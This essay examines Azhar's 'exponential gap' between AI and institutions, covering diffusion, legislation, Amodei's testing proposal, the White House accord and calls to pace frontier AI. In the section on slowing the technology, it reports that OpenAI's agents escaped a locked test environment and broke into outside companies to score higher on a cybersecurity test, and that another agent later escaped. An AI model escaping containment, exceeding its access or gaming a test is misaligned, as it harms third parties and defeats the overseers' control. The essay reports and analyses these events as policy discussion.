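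AI has advanced far beyond what Azhar described. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by people. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Because people assess whole projects, this is some evidence against the view that AI improves quickly only on tidy tasks. The score doubled about four times in thirteen months, but it can't keep growing exponentially, because it can double only once more before it reaches 100 per cent.

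The supply of computing power is still growing very fast, but more slowly than it was. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This measures how much computing power people buy, not how much better a chip gets for the same money, though Wright's law depends on that kind of sales growth. Epoch AI has also argued that growth will slow further because the next facilities take so long to build. A data centre that draws more than a gigawatt takes two to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two.

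### Institutions as brakes

The most consequential objection concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. An AI model does little good or harm until people use it. If hospitals, banks and courts are slow to adopt AI, they also delay its effects, which partly closes the exponential gap.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change limits the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI capability does. They accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but every new drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had made the stronger claim, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*,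 that in a broad set of fields the diffusion of AI lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons.

On this view, Azhar should compare institutions with how much technology is used, not with what it can do, and use rises much less steeply than capability. Kapoor and colleagues add that AI's abilities are uneven, with a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

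They do think slow institutions cause harm, however. People die while a useful drug waits ten years for approval, and Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether simulation and better procedures could shorten the trials. Azhar would also call that delay part of the gap. Both sides agree that institutions need serious reform, and they differ mainly on whether technology will outpace institutions in the meantime.

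Institutional rules slow down the users who follow them, and those are often the more careful ones. Trials hold back a drug company because it needs a licence to sell anything, but a criminal doesn't need a licence to write malicious code with AI, and a student doesn't need one to write an essay with it. Few of the people who use AI every week had to ask an institution first.

More surprisingly, safety concerns seem to be a weak brake on AI even in critical infrastructure, where one would expect a decades-long delay if it happened anywhere. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks.

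Azhar himself has used a version of the diffusion argument. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI replaces office workers so quickly that it sets off an economic crisis by 2028. On 1 March, Azhar replied in Exponential View (2026) that computing power was too scarce for events to move that fast, which gave people time to adapt. The shortage was real, and Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, wrote that several frontier labs had told him they feared they had not spent enough on computing.

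But this is less reassuring than Kapoor and colleagues' argument. A hospital that adopts a new system slowly can use the time to test it, while a chip shortage delays everyone, whether or not they use the time. The delay may not last, either. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them, though it expects growth to slow.

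### Institutions that jump

Azhar draws institutions as an almost flat line. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, has long criticised the idea that law trails behind technology, which she calls the "law lag". She argues that patent law, company law, public research funding and liability rules help decide which technologies people develop in the first place. Saying that law lags also suggests that scientists and engineers should lead, and she thinks citizens ought to have a say in that.

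Her criticism fits AI fairly well. Developers trained their models on other people's writing under existing copyright law, and they raised the money through companies whose investors have limited liability under the law. But her criticism doesn't remove the problem of delay. Patent law may have shaped the voice-cloning industry, but the American rule on authenticating voice recordings is still out of date.

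Legislators are also speeding up. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted one AI-related law passed by American states in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The 2024 total was 2.7 times the 2023 total, a slightly faster rise than the recent growth in AI chips. If each doubling in the technology required only one new rule, the states would be far ahead. The count doesn't measure whether the laws suit the technology, and many of them deal with narrow matters such as faked images in elections. But it suggests that timing and fit are more of a problem than a shortage of laws.

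The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is even harder to describe as institutional inaction. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the Defense Department moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. About a month later, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the designation.

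Two days after the department's announcement, Azhar blamed old statutes in Exponential View. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was last substantially updated in 2008, he wrote, and the rules for defence contracts treat software as a passive tool. Neither covers a system that can piece together scattered surveillance data in minutes, and he concluded that "raw executive power rushed into that gap."

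This has some merit, since clear rules on military AI would have left the two sides less to fight over. But Congress has amended the surveillance act several times since 2008, most recently in 2024, so a lot depends on what "substantially" means. The dispute was also partly an ordinary one about whether a supplier may refuse a powerful customer's terms. And the judge could intervene without a new AI statute, relying in part on the First Amendment, which dates from 1791.

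In June the government acted again, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both for every customer. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* treats the episode as a sign that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it. But the government changed who could use two leading models in less than a day, without the pressure of a world war. The problem was that an order about foreigners also took the models away from Americans.

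The number of people who have to agree explains such differences in speed better than Azhar's appeal to stability. A few officials can issue a government department's order and a single judge can block it, but a statute needs majorities in two chambers and usually a president's signature. So when a technology moves quickly, decisions tend to pass to whoever needs the fewest people to make them. This supports Azhar's claim that the exponential gap is about power, although in this case the power went to the executive branch and not to the people who understood the technology first.

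## Speed up institutions, slow the technology, or steer it

Slowing the technology or speeding up institutions could close the gap in Azhar's diagram. If institutions take three years to respond and the technology doubles every seven months, it grows 35-fold before they respond. Halving the response time would cut that growth to about sixfold, and so would doubling the doubling time. Doing both would cut it to about 2.4-fold. The choice therefore depends on which change people can actually bring about and what the drawbacks would be. Azhar thinks speeding up institutions is the only realistic option.

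### Azhar's case against braking

His main reason is that nobody controls the pace of technology. In his book, a virologist who wants quicker genome sequencing looks for better chemistry, faster processors and more storage. A householder wants more efficient solar panels, and a farmer wants a more precise way to spread fertiliser. Their separate demands push the technologies forward, and there is no single office that a government could order to stop. In the Cambridge lecture transcribed by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, he added that people cannot take knowledge back once it is out.

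He also told that audience that a state that banned a line of development would be out-competed. He said Russians want an iPhone, not the Russian equivalent. He thinks slowing technology would do harm even if it worked, because cutting carbon emissions requires cheaper renewable energy, and poor countries cannot afford to provide healthcare and schooling the expensive way rich countries did.

Competition is a reason for one country not to slow a technology alone, but several countries might be able to slow it together. The argument about benefits depends on the technology, since a government could slow others without slowing solar panels. Only the claim that nobody is in charge would rule out slowing technology at all, and it is much truer of solar panels than of frontier AI.

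### Steering by argument and by money

Azhar is more hopeful about steering technology, because he thinks people shape its direction through values and storytelling. Venture capital for climate technology was rising quickly around 2020, and he credits the activist Greta Thunberg with the "real trigger point", because she changed the story investors believed. He also wants people to listen to technology whistleblowers and to say openly that Amazon's workers should be allowed to unionise.

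It is hard to tell how much Thunberg mattered, because batteries and solar panels were getting cheaper anyway and would have attracted investors without her. The German solar subsidies are better evidence that people can steer technology. Under Wright's law, a product gets cheaper as people buy more of it, so a government can steer by choosing what to subsidise. But subsidies steer by speeding something up, which works less well when the same product has good and bad uses. A subsidy can favour solar power over coal, but an AI model that finds software flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker too.

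### Institutions that can bend

To speed up institutions, Azhar offers three design principles. Flexibility means assuming that circumstances may change, as a traveller does when packing for Amsterdam rather than the Seychelles. Resilience means withstanding bad surprises. He says designers of institutions neglected it for forty years in favour of efficiency. Commonality, the most important to him, means giving people shared goals and a part in decisions.

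His best example of flexibility is the regulatory sandbox, in which a banking regulator lets firms try new products under supervision and learns about the risks before it writes permanent rules. For resilience, he suggests a badge for internet-connected devices whose makers promise security updates, since a neglected smart light bulb can let an attacker into a network. Since April 2024, Britain has gone part of the way by requiring manufacturers to state how long they will provide such updates.

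*Exponential change creates a growing gap between the old and new* (Belton, 2021), an interview for the investment firm Baillie Gifford, gives two more of Azhar's examples. Wikipedia and open-source software show how people can run something in common. Denmark lets employers hire and fire quickly but guarantees dismissed workers up to 90 per cent of their previous pay. Danish workers can move between jobs as technology changes, while the rules and insurance need not change very often. Azhar's two lines obscure the fact that an institution can cope with fast change without changing fast itself.

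He also describes a Chinese approach, "let the bullets fly", in which the state allows experiments and quickly cracks down on those it dislikes. He doubts that it would suit a democracy, but it is fast. In July 2021 China barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, and the largest listed tutoring firms lost more than half their market value within days.

That episode shows how flexible rules create legal uncertainty. A firm that spends two years designing a product to meet a rule can lose its investment if officials revise the rule in the meantime. Flexibility also gives officials more discretion, which they can use to punish a critic or favour a friend. It also makes regulatory capture easier, where an industry gets its regulator to serve it. Sandbox staff learn about a product largely from the company selling it. Every revision also gives lobbyists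 another chance to influence the rules, which helps big companies because they can afford to take part each time.

Azhar says little about how to limit these drawbacks. In a podcast for Microsoft, he praised the EU for balancing flexibility with firm boundaries, and argued that technology companies must be "at the table" because they often know more than governments do. He then asked what an institution that brought everyone together should look like but did not answer, and anyone designing one would have to decide how many votes the companies get.

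In *Institutions*, a later page on his website, Azhar reduces the remedy to three capabilities. Exponential literacy is an understanding of how compounding technologies behave. Institutional agility is the ability to reorganise quickly. Directional clarity means acting boldly on a clear trend even while the figures are still ambiguous. The page invites leaders to book a talk, so it would be unfair to expect detailed policy, but Azhar names no agency or trigger for action, and he doesn't say who decides that a trajectory is clear. He also treats direction less as something the public can choose, as it could in Cambridge, than as something a perceptive executive can see coming.

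### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been much more specific about frontier AI. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares government to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. He writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law.

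So far Amodei's argument matches Azhar's diagnosis, but he also defends some of the delay. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then could easily have targeted the wrong things. He cites Anthropic's voluntary safety policy as an example. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements, minor ones could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws are a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma because they make developers disclose their safety procedures, which gives lawmakers better evidence.

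Amodei thinks that evidence has now arrived. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he expects biological risks to follow. He wants AI models regulated in a similar way to how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only because of those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

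The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a looser version in which developers could opt in to oversight by competing private bodies. In return, they would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition could help these bodies keep up with the technology, but developers might also choose the most lenient one, so Ball includes safeguards against that.

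Ball also gives reasons to doubt Amodei's compute threshold. Even if officials adjust the threshold over time, it still applies to a model, and developers now change their models almost weekly. Ball would instead regulate the company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. That seems more workable because a company changes more slowly than its models.

In medicine, by contrast, Amodei worries that AI could swamp regulators with new drug candidates, when a drug already typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system. He suggests that agencies decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI simulation in place of, say, some animal tests, so that they can adopt the method as soon as it works. This is one of the few concrete proposals for shortening a delay without rushing the decision, because the agency does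 its thinking beforehand.

Critics objected to Amodei as much as to his proposal. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*, an unsigned commentary, collects online forum complaints that a leading company was asking the state to hold back its competitors. It says the critics have a point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or alter. Small publishers of such models could struggle to pay for testing, and a duty to keep the parameters secure makes little sense for a model its developer gives away. Amodei does not address this.

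The Context also complains that Amodei assumes the exponential will continue instead of arguing that it will. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time suggests the assumption has held up well since June. More importantly, the testing proposal doesn't depend on it. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, existing models could still help hackers, and there would still be a case for testing them. Amodei needs the exponential mainly to justify the urgency and the harsher measures he thinks may come later.

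### The White House accord

The US government chose a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, which leaves the industry to regulate itself.

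The companies and the administration's AI task force did not agree on dates for the accord until December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
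| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The accord's timeline is extremely fast by the standards of the EU AI Act, with about four months between signature and the last deadline. But the pledges are voluntary, and the administration moved this quickly partly because it asked for very little that anyone could enforce. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, keep its promise and learn nothing from the audit for a year. Liu's strict test requires a government's response to do something like change an enforceable obligation, so by that test the accord probably doesn't end the institutional lag.

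### The case for lowering the fast line

Meanwhile, people inside the AI companies had begun to call for slowing the technology. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

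Amodei signed it, and by September he had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued this because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then an attempt at a global agreement.

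He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Studying the dangers of those weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks a pause of even a year or two would be valuable. Whether somebody can use the extra time is a sensible test for any proposal to slow down, and Azhar's argument lacks such a test.

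In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added speed limits to his outline for legislation, though it still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to the September essay, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and as the leader in the race it had obvious reasons to like a speed limit, which would make it harder to overtake.

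On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) summarises the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

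It does suggest a measure, called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower is better, so a cap on capability means a floor under perplexity.

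Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this one is a poor basis for a limit. Labs measure it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks it is easy to game, and that capping it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

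In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If that carries over to the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because labs would probably shift effort to whatever the cap didn't restrict.

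An imperfect limit that roughly halves the speed of exponential growth could still give legislators a lot more time. If the same ratio applied to METR's time horizons, the doubling time would go from 3.6 months to about 7, and growth during a three-year delay would fall from about 1,000-fold to about 37-fold.

### Few firms, scarce chips

Azhar's premise that nobody is in charge fits frontier AI badly. No small group could have slowed solar power once thousands of manufacturers, installers and householders were involved. But six companies, few enough to fit around a table at the White House, included most of the leading American AI developers and the main supplier of their chips. Ball similarly argues that because so few firms build frontier systems, the government can use the law to find out what they are doing without a huge expansion.

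Governments could also control AI through chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs. Members would verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. The United States already uses a cruder form of control by restricting chip exports. Amodei credits these restrictions with much of the US lead over China. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, they have already slowed AI development in China.

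OpenAI's experience also bears on Azhar's warning about competition. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". So a leading company can stop briefly without collapsing, but it loses ground to competitors and will be reluctant to stop often. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. An agreement can solve that problem if each lab can check that the others are keeping it. According to The Decoder, the employees said in their statement that the tools for such coordination did not yet exist.

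The problem is harder between states because no government can enforce a bargain between the United States and China. Amodei wants talks with China but also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and each side could use that reasoning to keep racing. The two countries have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller commitment than letting each other's inspectors count chips.

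Open-weight models also limit what slowing the technology can achieve. In 2025 Ball estimated that any expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as algorithms improve and computing costs fall. OpenAI expects open models around the world to approach today's frontier. A pause that applied only to the leading labs would delay new dangers at first, but other developers would keep catching up. After a year or so, the delay would depend on whether the agreement covered them too. To deal with this, *An International Agreement* proposes controlling the chips that every developer needs, though it concedes that new capabilities or development methods could weaken the scheme.

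Azhar's point about lost benefits still holds, since slower AI could delay cures. But drug approval delays them too. A new medicine now takes seven or eight years. If better approval cut a year from that, patients could get the medicine just as soon even if the AI that helped design it arrived a year late.
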